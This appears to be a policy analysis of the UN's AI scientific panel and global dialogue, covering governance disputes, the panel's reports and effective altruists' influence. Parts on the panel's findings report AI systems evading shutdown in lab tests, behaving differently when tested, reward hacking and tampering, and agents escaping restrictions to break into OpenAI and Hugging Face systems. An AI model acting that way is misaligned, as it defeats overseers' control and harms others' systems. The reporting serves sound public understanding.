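Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their judgement, and members must keep doing so, but disclosing a conflict does not disqualify anyone. Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology firms, according to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an article by Oweke, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations. Morse and colleagues would have kept such people off the main committee and allowed up to three in each working group. Company employees know things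 that outsiders don't, which is a reason to include them, but the other Panel members will have to judge when they should sit out a discussion.

The resolution also doesn't require the UN to publish what members disclose, and it doesn't specify who decides whether a conflict is serious. Ukraine raised this problem in February 2026, when it objected that Russia's nominee helped manage a leading state-owned bank.

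### Who pays?

The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources", which in practice means relying on existing UN staff while the UN is cutting posts. It also encourages governments, companies and foundations to donate, including for travel from developing countries, as long as the donations are public. An AI company could therefore help fund the Panel that assesses its products.

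The panel's members are unpaid. AEI worries that experts from poorer countries, who may have fewer resources in their existing jobs, will find it harder to take part. Even a geographically balanced panel could then rely on the members whose employers give them time and assistants.

States also disagreed over who should run the secretariat. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries before he joined the Council, recalls that UN agencies competed over AI and lobbied governments to protect their own roles. Member states did not want to give the job to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies alone, so they asked for support from across the UN system. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from ITU and UNESCO. The secretariat does not direct the Panel's scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

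### Should governments approve the science?

People often call the Panel an IPCC for AI, and Envoy's *Can the U.N. save us from the AI reckoning?*, a magazine article about the co-facilitators, calls it the "Intergovernmental Panel on AI". But governments have far more control over the climate panel. They help decide what it will study, and they review its drafts. Scientists write the full report, and then representatives of 195 governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line.

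This gives the IPCC unusual political weight, because a government that has approved a sentence about rising seas can't easily dismiss it later. But an assessment takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. A seven-year report on AI finished in 2026 would have begun in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

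Oweke recalls that negotiators argued over the Panel's independence from governments. Developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the Panel's administration and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed giving governments any influence. Oweke was on one side of this argument, but his account fits the outcome, in which states have no say over the text of the Panel's reports. The Panel's co-chairs can only update the Assembly and hear its views, up to twice a year, which they first did in June 2026.

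The richer countries were probably right about approval. Line-by-line negotiation every year would take up most of the time for research, and the governments with the most advanced AI industries would have strong reasons to soften the findings. But Pouget and colleagues were also right that governments have little stake in a report they did not help write. A minister who dislikes it can point out that no government agreed to what the 40 people on the panel wrote.

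Independence also meant that the Panel had to set its own rules. At the IPCC, member states set the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and disagreement. Oweke says that governments could not agree on detailed rules for the AI Panel and settled for a vague resolution, so its members had to write their own while producing a first report in about four months. When the Assembly appointed them, Britain urged them to agree on how they would handle evidence and differences of opinion, and to publish the procedures.

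### Why military AI is missing

The ban on military subjects became stricter during the negotiations. In June 2025, the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) mentioned only that the Compact itself dealt with the non-military domain. The third revision, dated 24 June, applied the limit to the resolution. The fourth, in July, extended it to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and states adopted that wording almost unchanged.

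The drafts don't show who asked for military AI to be excluded. The most likely reason is that several powerful states are developing it and would not have accepted a UN body that examined it. States already discuss autonomous weapons in a separate forum in Geneva, so there was also an argument that including military AI would duplicate that work.

The exclusion prevents the Panel from assessing some of the dangers that first brought AI into the UN's work on existential risk. The 2023 hazards report by Stauffer and colleagues covered autonomous weapons and faulty military decisions, and the Future of Life Institute's consultation called for countries to agree on ways to prevent AI-enabled weapons from escalating a crisis.

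The line between civilian and military AI is also hard to draw. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help a hospital to protect its computers or an army to attack a power station. The Panel can presumably study the model and its criminal uses, but not its military ones. Tech Policy Press' *The Three Temptations Facing the UN’s First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva* goes too far in arguing that avoiding security would make the Dialogue largely irrelevant because competition between states now shapes so much of AI policy. Most countries also need help with civilian problems such as fraud, safety testing and access to computing power. But the UN's new bodies are poorly placed to address the risk of an AI-driven war.

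### The United States votes no

The United States let the resolution pass in August 2025, although it was willing to vote alone. At the same meeting, it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. In *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, Mishra and Manger (2025) welcomed the consensus as a substantive step at a difficult time for multilateral work. American inattention may have contributed to the consensus. The United States had no confirmed ambassador to the UN during the negotiations, though Gómez told Envoy that he assumed Washington was supervising its diplomats' part in the talks.

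In February 2026, when Guterres's list of 40 names came before the Assembly, the United States demanded a recorded vote and called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Its representative wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

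The Assembly appointed the list by 117 votes to two, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, though Ukraine supported the Panel and objected only to the Russian nominee. Another 72 states did not vote. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China. China asked the Panel to treat help for developing countries as a core issue, which is a different priority from the risks of advanced AI.

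The complaint about regulation is weak, because the Panel can't regulate anything or even recommend that others do so. The American objection doesn't stop Americans from serving, and the United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Vipin Kumar, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota. But it could still harm the Panel, which depends on voluntary funding and on what AI companies choose to reveal. Many of the leading companies are American, and if their government regards the Panel as an overreach, those companies will find it easier to refuse its requests for unpublished safety data.

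## What have the AI panel and dialogue achieved so far?

By December 2026, the Panel had published one report and one shorter brief, and the Dialogue had met once, for two days. The Panel has done better than its vague mandate suggested. It has told every government that nobody can yet guarantee control of advanced AI systems, and assessed a serious incident within about two months. The Dialogue brought most of the world's governments together but produced no agreement. Neither body has changed the rules for any AI company, and neither has the power to.

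### What did the Panel find?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after its members first met and five days before the Dialogue opened. The report covers seven domains:

1. AI science and where it is heading
2. Uses in science, health, education and agriculture
3. The economy
4. Security and the environment
5. Human rights, information and democracy
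6. Culture, personal autonomy and child safety
7. Management, governance and reliability

The Panel's most striking figures are on capability. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. On a set of PhD-level science questions, it rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. The Panel also cites a study which found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. If it doubles every five months, AI that can now do a job that takes a programmer four hours could do a 32-hour job, or four working days, 15 months later.

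Such figures date quickly. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put the best FrontierMath score at 94% by September.

The Panel devotes a case study to cybersecurity. One recent model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for being unusually secure. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in its Firefox browser in 2025, but with help from advanced models it fixed 423 in April 2026. The Panel points out that attackers can also use models to find flaws.

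The Panel warns that the gap between what AI can do and how well people manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It describes two main ways this could happen. Novices could use AI to do serious damage, for instance through cyberattacks or biotechnology, or people could lose control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems have already broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising when someone is testing them, so a system might behave well in a test and badly afterwards. In the press release, Bengio said more bluntly that science cannot currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

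The report doesn't use the word "existential", although the Pact does. Forty experts from every region probably found "catastrophic" easier to agree on. The omission matters little, because the Panel describes the mechanism that worries longtermists most, and officials can act on that without agreeing on a name for the worst case.

Much of the report is about harms that are already happening. The Panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. It describes how machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". It also shows how few countries have much say over AI, with the United States hosting 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China 15%. Pouget and colleagues had expected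 that a UN report would need this breadth to win governments' support. With so much to cover, the report discusses loss of control only a few paragraphs at a time, across several chapters.

### How sure is the Panel?

The Panel's members affirm broad agreement with the report, but none has to endorse every point. Unlike the IPCC, the Panel doesn't tie words such as "likely" to ranges of probability. It mostly conveys uncertainty by using "may" and "could", setting conflicting studies side by side, and listing questions that science can't yet answer.

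This works quite well for economics, because a finance minister can see how far apart the experts are. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. Forecasts of the gains from AI range from under 1% of extra productivity over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold.

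The Panel offers nothing comparable for catastrophe. Readers can't tell whether its members put the chance of losing control of AI at one in ten or one in ten thousand, or whether they disagree by that much. The Panel has a reasonable excuse, since any number would be a judgement rather than a measurement. But part of its job is to document scientific disagreement, and an anonymous survey of the 40 members would have done that with little effort.

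The Panel lists engineered pandemics among the open questions. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but the Panel considers the extent of the risk "poorly understood". It also leaves out any military aspects of the subject because its mandate doesn't cover them.

The report shows signs of haste. Its executive summary compares jobs in 2018 with those in 1945, while its economics chapter makes the same comparison with 1940. Slips like this don't affect the main findings, but a government that dislikes the report could use them against it.

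### Acting before the evidence is clear

The Panel's best-known idea is the "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The Panel took this idea from the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also leads.

The Panel cannot recommend policies, so it can't tell governments whether acting too early or too late would be the worse mistake, but it does lean towards acting. It says that mistakes with AI are not always reversible and that most of the necessary instruments already exist. It also calls the arrival of AI agents (systems that can plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) a step change that "demands action". Guterres, who was free to recommend policies, told governments at the launch, "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

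The dilemma is real, but it supports some early measures better than others. A law that requires companies to report serious incidents is cheap, produces some of the missing evidence, and is easy to repeal. Stopping large training runs would cost far more if the danger turned out to be small. A government that accepts the Panel's reasoning therefore has a strong case for requiring incident reports now. To justify stopping training runs, it also needs a view on how likely the catastrophe is, which the Panel doesn't offer.

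### Two days in Geneva

More than 3,000 people attended the first Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, an article from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants, perhaps because it defines a participant differently.

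On either count, this was a far wider group than usual. The Panel cites a UN finding that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. For many of their officials, Geneva was probably the first such meeting where their country had the same standing as the United States or China.

The Panel had an hour on the first morning to present its report, according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Two hours of high-level government speeches followed, then an hour for companies, academics and civil society groups, all under the heading "Harnessing the benefits of AI for all". In the afternoon, the sessions on AI's wider implications and on gaps between countries took place at the same time, so a one-person delegation could attend only one of them. The United Nations had also planned a theme on safe, secure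 and trustworthy AI.

In place of a negotiated text, the co-chairs released an 18-page summary on 8 September, as the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes. They found four areas of "emerging convergence". UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* quotes the first two:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh the risks and build real capacity as well as access.
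- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.

CADE lists human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation among the other recurring themes. Loss of control is not on its list, although the Panel had opened the meeting with a report that warned about it.

These themes are much closer to what China and many developing countries wanted than to American policy. But "convergence" is the co-chairs' judgement, and no government has had to accept it. The co-chairs also recorded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which includes nearly all the questions on which governments could disagree.

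### The OpenAI and Hugging Face brief

On 21 September 2026 the Panel published its first thematic brief. It covers an incident between May and July in which AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around their restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

In the brief, the Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This definition is fairly broad, since a system can meet it without taking over anything or even doing much damage. The Panel uses "severe loss of control" for something worse, and doesn't claim that the severe form happened in July.

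The Panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) gives Bengio's version of the argument. Researchers had long warned that three things together could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In this incident, all three were present in a real system.

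The Panel's main findings go beyond the one case:

- Stopping these agents doesn't show that people can control more capable ones, because greater capability also helps a misaligned system to find loopholes and hide what it is doing.
- Current training methods can create the problem. An agent may learn to get a high score without doing the task properly ("reward hacking") or to interfere with the scoring itself ("reward tampering").
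- Failures can cross company and national borders, and no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.
- AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security" as well as company management.

At the UN, collective security is the Security Council's job. Two days after the brief came out, Bengio attended a Council meeting on AI and international security. Unlike the Panel, the Council can discuss military AI.

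The Panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, according to its summary page, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It distinguishes what the incident showed from what might follow with better systems. It also says that nobody's being able to predict a severe loss of control is not evidence that AI will stay controllable. The Panel reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage danger, and presents their methods as options without recommending any.

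Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) dates the breach of Hugging Face to July, so the brief took about two months. That is very fast for the UN, especially for 40 unpaid experts with other jobs. The Panel saved some time by releasing an unedited version, so that leaders arriving in New York for the General Assembly could read it.

The Panel could also move quickly because others had done the investigating. It relied on disclosures by the two companies, wider research and an inquiry by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. If the companies had stayed silent, the Panel would have had very little to write about. The brief is good evidence that the Panel can digest information quickly, but the Panel hasn't yet had to obtain information that a company would rather keep to itself, so it is unclear whether it can.

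### Misaligned agents or careless companies?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) think the Panel drew the wrong lesson. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, they object to the Panel's choice of case, its framing of that case, its proposed solution and its lack of openness. Virginia Dignum sat on the advisory body that proposed the Panel.

Their main complaint is that the Panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem. If a company lets dangerous software escape onto somebody else's computers, the law already holds the company liable. Treating the agents as the problem makes the company look like a bystander. California took a similar view when it sued OpenAI in November, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

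The criticism is partly fair. The Panel is mostly concerned with how agents acquire goals, and a legislator could conclude that only computer scientists can help. But the press release calls neglected basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson", and the company was responsible for the surroundings in Bengio's argument. The July report had also noted that liability rules need to settle who is responsible for what an agent does.

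The disagreement is about whether a careful company could have trained agents that didn't behave like this. If it could, liability gives companies a reason to take that care. The Panel thinks that nobody yet knows how to do it reliably. If the Panel is right, the threat of lawsuits might usefully persuade companies to confine their agents better or delay them, but companies still wouldn't know how to train safe ones. A government could sensibly pursue both stricter liability and research, since the liability wouldn't hinder the research.

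Tucker and colleagues make a stronger case about openness. The UN doesn't have to publish the members' conflicts of interest, and a body that asks companies to be more transparent should expect questions about that.

### Where are decisions about frontier AI made?

Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can inspect a laboratory, compel a company to disclose its test results, set binding rules or stop a training run. The Panel acknowledges that government experts therefore mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, and that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

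Several other forums deal with AI, and they have much the same weakness.

| Forum | Who takes part | Main result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Panel | 40 experts appointed by the Assembly | One report and one brief | Depends on what others disclose |
| The Dialogue | All UN member states, with companies and civil society | A co-chairs' summary | No agreement between states |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Academics, with backing from 30 countries at the start | Reports on advanced AI since 2024 | No formal link to any decision |
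| AI summits | Invited governments and companies | Four summits since 2023 | No continuous work between meetings |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies and invited partners | Commitments on child safety | China is not a member |
| US–China talks | Two governments | A dialogue and a channel for incidents | Few published details |

The *International AI Safety Report* is the Panel's closest rival. Thirty countries agreed to support it at the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and neither governments nor companies control its content. It is probably the best place to start for an official who wants to understand the risks of advanced AI in depth. The Panel covers more subjects, and its mandate from the General Assembly makes it harder for a government to dismiss its findings as the view of a few rich countries. Together, the two look rather like the pair of reports that Pouget and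 colleagues had recommended, except that the UN report also comes out every year.

The AI summits have moved from Bletchley to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The Panel finds the existing venues partial and ad hoc, and calls a platform at the UN a promising addition, though a UN panel is likely to favor a UN platform. The G7 is smaller and can be more specific. According to Brookings, its members agreed in 2026 on coordinated measures against AI-generated images of child abuse and on chatbots that adapt their language for children, and they discussed sharing information about incidents. France, the host, also brought in India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt.

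The talks between the United States and China matter more for frontier AI, because companies in those two countries build almost all the leading models. Axios reported in September that the two governments would start a dialogue on AI and open a channel for incidents. When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump announced that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) describes in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury Secretary added that humans would always have to be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks contains this promise. Such a promise would still be a bigger step than any the UN's AI bodies could take, because states have barred them from addressing military AI.

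For now, companies make most of the important decisions. The private sector produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and the Panel observes that firms decide which safeguards to use, when a model is too dangerous to release and who gets access. In spring 2026, developers kept the models that were finding old software flaws from the public and gave a selected group of organisations early use of them. This was arguably responsible, but the developers made the decision under thresholds they had written themselves and without any outside check.

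Governments have the next most influence over AI, especially those with large markets or leading AI companies. The EU, for example, will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The UN's influence is indirect. If the Panel persuades officials in Washington, Beijing or Brussels that a danger is real, those officials can act on it.

### Build the forum now, or wait for a crisis?

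The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, thinks that the UN has built something useful because only the UN can bring in every country on formally equal terms, with companies and civil society present. In its post, the center also acknowledges that a forum open to everyone has trouble agreeing on more than the minimum all participants will accept. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) likewise describes a rare opportunity, as countries' other options for cooperating are shrinking.

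Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) is gloomier, arguing that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too great to ignore.

History gives some support to both. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, states took only five months to adopt a treaty on early warning of nuclear accidents. It took a disaster to get them to agree, but they moved quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and could host the negotiations. Agreement can be difficult even after a crisis. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and more than six years later governments were still arguing about how to share samples of dangerous pathogens.

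The July incident was a small test of the Chatham House view. It produced warnings, a brief and lawsuits, but no binding international rule by December. That doesn't refute the view, because the breach did little visible harm to the public and most voters could ignore it. The channel between the United States and China for incidents came within weeks of the breach, though nobody has shown that one led to the other.

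Waiting for a crisis works only if people survive the first real one and can learn from it, but longtermists are concerned with disasters that allow no second attempt. They therefore have good reason to prepare while governments are still reluctant. For example, they could draft an agreement on incident reports that diplomats could adopt within weeks of a serious scare.

This is probably the best argument for the Dialogue, but the role would be demanding. The atomic energy agency had inspectors, technical staff and nearly 30 years of experience when Chernobyl happened, while the Dialogue meets for two days a year and has borrowed staff. States could still use it to keep a draft ready, but its first session did not produce one.

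### New York, May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. In October, the Assembly's president chose the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis to lead it, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). South Korea hosted the 2024 AI summit, so its diplomats know the subject.

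The new co-chairs have a harder task than the first pair, because they must get governments to agree on "common understandings" that will inform the Compact's review. They had about six and a half months between their appointment and the meeting. The Center on International Cooperation wants them to use the Panel's work to choose the themes and organise the consultations. The Panel's next annual report should be ready in time, according to its *Preliminary Report* page, and its members plan briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and whether existing AI rules work.

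Child protection is the most likely subject of an early agreement. It stood out in Geneva, the G7 has already acted on it, and no government wants to be seen opposing it. Help for developing countries is also popular, but it would need funding.

Sharing information about AI incidents would do more to reduce catastrophic risk. The Panel's brief argues that no country sees enough incidents by itself, and the Simon Institute had asked for shared reports as early as 2023. But sharing would also be harder to agree on, because American companies would have to supply many of the reports and their government voted against appointing the Panel. A modest version could begin without the United States if countries that already collect such reports sent summaries to the Panel. It would miss many of the most important cases unless American states such as California, which has its own reporting law, found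 a way to contribute.

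## How much of this was the work of effective altruists?

Effective altruists were probably responsible for a small part of it. They very likely helped put the phrase "existential risk" into *Our Common Agenda*, and they may have helped secure the Declaration's definition of future generations. The Panel would almost certainly exist without them. None of this is certain, because the best evidence would come from the officials and diplomats who wrote the texts, and they rarely have a reason to say whose ideas they used.

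### How to test for influence

Political scientists have had the same problem with environmental groups at UN negotiations. Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, argue that a non-governmental organisation (NGO) has influence when it intentionally passes on information that changes how negotiators behave. It is much harder to show that the information changed anyone's behaviour than that an NGO passed it on. A submission on a UN website shows that a group sent something, but not that a delegate read it or acted differently because of it.

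Andresen and Gulbrandsen, writing about green groups and climate agreements, point out that studies often confuse influence with access, activities or resources. Readers could easily make the same mistake with the Simon Institute's first-year counts of events and contacts. Officials may also prefer to meet people who already agree with them, so a group can have excellent access without changing anyone's mind.

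Betsill and Corell recommend combining several methods and kinds of evidence. Three tests suit the UN texts:

1. Process tracing follows an idea from the advocate to the text through dated documents and witnesses. A complete trail might include a memo, a meeting, the drafts before and after it, and a drafter who remembers why the sentence changed.
2. A comparison sets what a group asked for beside what states adopted.
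3. A counterfactual test asks who else wanted the same thing, and what would have happened if the group had stayed at home.

A companion article, *A Comparative Look at NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (Corell and Betsill 2001), applied the same framework to the talks on the Desertification Convention and the Kyoto Protocol. *In Search of Reasoned Consensus* adds statistics. Before tracing individual cases, it looks across many negotiations for a link between the presence of NGOs and the use of reasoning and persuasion. Statistics can't help much here because there are only three UN texts.

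The comparison and the counterfactual test work best together, because matching wording is the strongest evidence of influence when only effective altruists were asking for it. Suppose you start with a 20% chance that a coalition changed a text, and that if it did, there was a 90% chance its wording would appear there. If other groups were pushing the same wording, it might have had a 60% chance of appearing without the coalition's influence, so finding it should raise your estimate only to 27%. If nobody else wanted it, that chance might be 5%, and finding it should raise your estimate to 82%.

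Betsill and Corell also try to control for over-determination, where each of several causes was enough to produce the result on its own. If three groups ask for an AI panel and any one request would have been enough, each group's counterfactual impact is zero, even though there would be no panel if none of them had asked. The Shapley value, which Sempere raised with the Simon Institute, gives each group a third of the credit.

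### Who else wanted the same things?

| | "Existential risk" in *Our Common Agenda* | The Declaration | The Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guterres and his office | Called climate change an existential threat in 2018 | Proposed it in 2021 | Proposed an AI advisory body in 2020 |
| Older campaigns and models | Decades of concern about nuclear war | Campaigns for a UN representative since 2007 | The climate panel, founded in 1988 |
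| Climate and youth groups | Climate change topped the public consultation | Among about 150 written inputs | Less relevant |
| Developing countries | Small islands used "existential" for rising seas | Pressed for development and fairness between countries | Wanted access to AI and more say in choosing experts |
| Events | COVID-19 | COVID-19 | ChatGPT's release in late 2022 |

Some of these groups claim credit too. The World Future Council's *Appointment of an Envoy on Future Generations at the United Nations* traces the campaign for a UN representative to the Council's Future Justice Commission in 2007. It claims that this work led to "codification" at the Rio summit in 2012 and helped bring about the proposal in *Our Common Agenda*. The first claim is overstated, since states at Rio only invited the Secretary-General to write a report. But when Guterres proposed a representative, the Council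 had spent 14 years asking for one, and the Simon Institute had existed for six months.

The coalitions also overlapped. Daouia Chalali and Thomas Hale wrote the 2024 proposal for a voice and a forum, and Chalali also supported the Council's Summit event on representing future generations. Dividing the credit between groups is rather artificial when the same people work with several of them.

### "Existential risk" in *Our Common Agenda*

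This is the best supported of the three claims. Ord's essay for the UN came out nine months earlier, and the Simon Institute reports personal contacts in the Secretary-General's office, which are a plausible route of influence. A general concern about climate change or COVID-19 would not have required a term such as "long-termism". But neither Ord nor the UN seems to have confirmed the claim.

*Our Common Agenda* was also the easiest text to influence. Guterres's staff wrote it, so one sympathetic official could add a paragraph without asking 193 governments. Ord's position at Oxford may have helped. Sempere (2021), in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, suggests that a parliament might listen to an Oxford professor on future generations because of the professorship, whatever the professor's field, and the same may be true of UN officials.

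In a comment on the Simon Institute's first-year update, Sempere gave a simpler reason for policymakers' new interest in such risks: COVID-19 had made them worry more about weird and unexpected events. That explains why officials were receptive in 2021, but not why they chose this vocabulary. Both explanations are probably true.

As a rough guess, there is a 75% chance that longtermists changed the report's wording, and perhaps a 10% chance that it would have had no section on major global risks without them. Guterres had been talking about climate change and nuclear weapons for years, and he was writing during a pandemic.

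The evidence is much better for what came next, the 2023 hazards report. The disaster risk office might have commissioned something else on the subject, but it would not have published this report without the Simon Institute, which co-wrote it and paid for much of the research. This is the clearest case of effective altruists causing something at the UN, though the report seems to have had little effect.

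### The Declaration

Effective altruists helped to make the case for a declaration. The best sign of their influence is the definition of future generations, which their coalition had recommended six months before the zero draft. But the coalition had taken its wording from the Maastricht Principles, which any delegate or legal adviser could have read and which human rights lawyers had their own reasons to promote. The match is therefore much closer to the 60% case than to the 5% case, and should raise an estimate of effective altruists' influence only a little.

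Existential risk, the most distinctively longtermist demand, is absent from the text. This is evidence against a large influence, but weaker evidence than it first seems. The coalition had already left the term out of its advice to ministers, so states may never have had to reject it. Dropping a demand to keep allies may well be sensible, but advocates who do so can't claim much credit for text their allies wanted anyway.

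The idea of protecting future generations was also much older than longtermism. Farsight's *How the UN Plans to Govern for Generations to Come* traces it through the Brundtland Commission's definition of sustainable development in 1987 and a UNESCO declaration on responsibilities towards future generations in 1997. Tilbury told Farsight that ten years earlier the term "future generations" was still on the political fringes. Its users were mainly activists, including people promoting the Iroquois principle that today's decisions should benefit descendants far into the future.

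Recent advocates could have mattered even if Tilbury's account is right, because something moved the subject from activist circles to the General Assembly. Longtermists may have helped, but so may Wales, Hungary and the lawyers who brought climate cases, all of whom were at work before the Simon Institute opened.

Tilbury also worried that governments would weaken the idea by attaching it to many existing issues, which is roughly what they did. The January 2023 brief had warned states against this. If the coalition had strongly influenced the negotiations, the Declaration would probably be shorter and say less about existing issues such as sport.

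Effective altruists may therefore deserve a modest share of the credit for the definition and very little for the rest. Guterres had proposed the Declaration before the coalition wrote its brief, and states would probably have adopted something similar without it.

### The Panel

The case that effective altruists played a large role in the Panel rests mostly on their access. The Simon Institute trained diplomats at its New York seminar and already knew someone who later became a co-facilitator, which gave it good opportunities to influence the talks. But Andresen and Gulbrandsen warn against counting this kind of access as influence.

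Comparing the institute's demands with what states agreed suggests that it had little influence. The institute didn't ask for a panel in 2023, its founders then favoured a slower UN report than the one states chose, and states did not adopt its most distinctive requests, such as red lines. By 2025 the institute wanted a panel that could work quickly, but several other groups did too, and everyone could see how fast AI was changing.

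The disputes that Oweke recalls, between richer and poorer governments and among UN agencies, explain the final design better than any think tank's proposal. By late 2023, the UN's own advisers and the heads of AI companies were also both suggesting a climate-style panel for AI, so the idea did not depend on any one group.

The training may still have had effects that comparing texts would not reveal. A delegate who understands why developers can't predict a model's abilities might resist a bad amendment, and nobody could tell from the final text. A researcher could look for such effects by interviewing people who attended the seminar and people from similar missions who did not. Until somebody does this, the claim that effective altruists shaped the Panel remains weak.

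### What do evaluators and funders think?

The Simon Institute doesn't seem to have published either of the evaluations it promised in 2022. Even the favourable testimony from other people in its first-year update is reported by the institute itself. For example, it reports that the bioweapons treaty's support unit welcomed a talk the institute had organised as a way to make catastrophic biological risks more visible.

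Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, did investigate the institute and, according to the update, found it promising but thought its record too short for a recommendation. The managers of the EA Infrastructure Fund were wary of the wider field. In their report on the fund's grants from May to August 2021, Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues thought work on improving institutions needed stronger strategic foundations before it could use large sums well.

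Later funders gave more, but have published little about why. Open Philanthropy's only stated reason for its grant is its focus on AI risk, which doesn't show what it thought of the earlier work on future generations.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund rejected the institute's first application without comment, but has since recommended money for it in three separate years. The fund's main group of advisers recommended most of the money in 2024 and all of it in 2025. None of the people publicly named in that group in 2024 was named there again in 2025, so the support probably doesn't come from a single loyal supporter.

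The Fund also calculates what an imaginary adviser with the average of everyone's views would recommend. For the Simon Institute, this came to $20,000 in 2024 and nothing in 2025. These figures suggest that the enthusiasm was concentrated among some of the advisers, though they aren't necessarily a poor verdict on the institute, since the main group may already have covered what it needed.

This kind of work is hard to evaluate from outside. Sempere began his 2021 project hoping to produce something like a charity evaluator's cost-effectiveness estimates, though many orders of magnitude less certain. He found the Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord worked, so hard to assess that he noticed he was relying on its status. He left out a British policy group because it had published too little. Quiet work with officials tends to be hard to assess for the same reason, and the groups that do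 it best may leave the least evidence.

### Would a small chance of success be enough?

Funders don't need to know that a project worked in order to think it worth trying. They can ask how likely success would have to be for the expected benefit to equal the cost:

break-even probability = cost ÷ value of the outcome

The institute's known grants come to about $3.4 million, and its first-year income brings the total to about $3.6 million. If the Future Fund's $820,000 never arrived, or went back to FTX's creditors, the total is about $2.8 million.

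Both totals are rough. Some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations may not have become grants. The fund also pays some money early, and adding those advances to the totals would count them twice. Much of the later money paid for work on AI after the institute had turned away from future generations. However, the totals leave out what Oxford, Cambridge and other partners spent.

| Assumed value of the outcome | Break-even at $2.8 million | Break-even at $3.6 million |
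|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 28% | 36% |
| $100 million | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| $1 billion | 0.28% | 0.36% |
| $10 billion | 0.028% | 0.036% |

At an assumed value of $1 billion, the institute needed about a 1 in 360 chance of making the difference to justify the lower cost estimate, or 1 in 280 to justify the higher one. The missing FTX money matters much less than the assumed value, which could easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

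If the work cut the risk of extinction by one in a million, for example, it would save 8,000 present-day lives in expectation. At $125,000 per life, that would be worth $1 billion.

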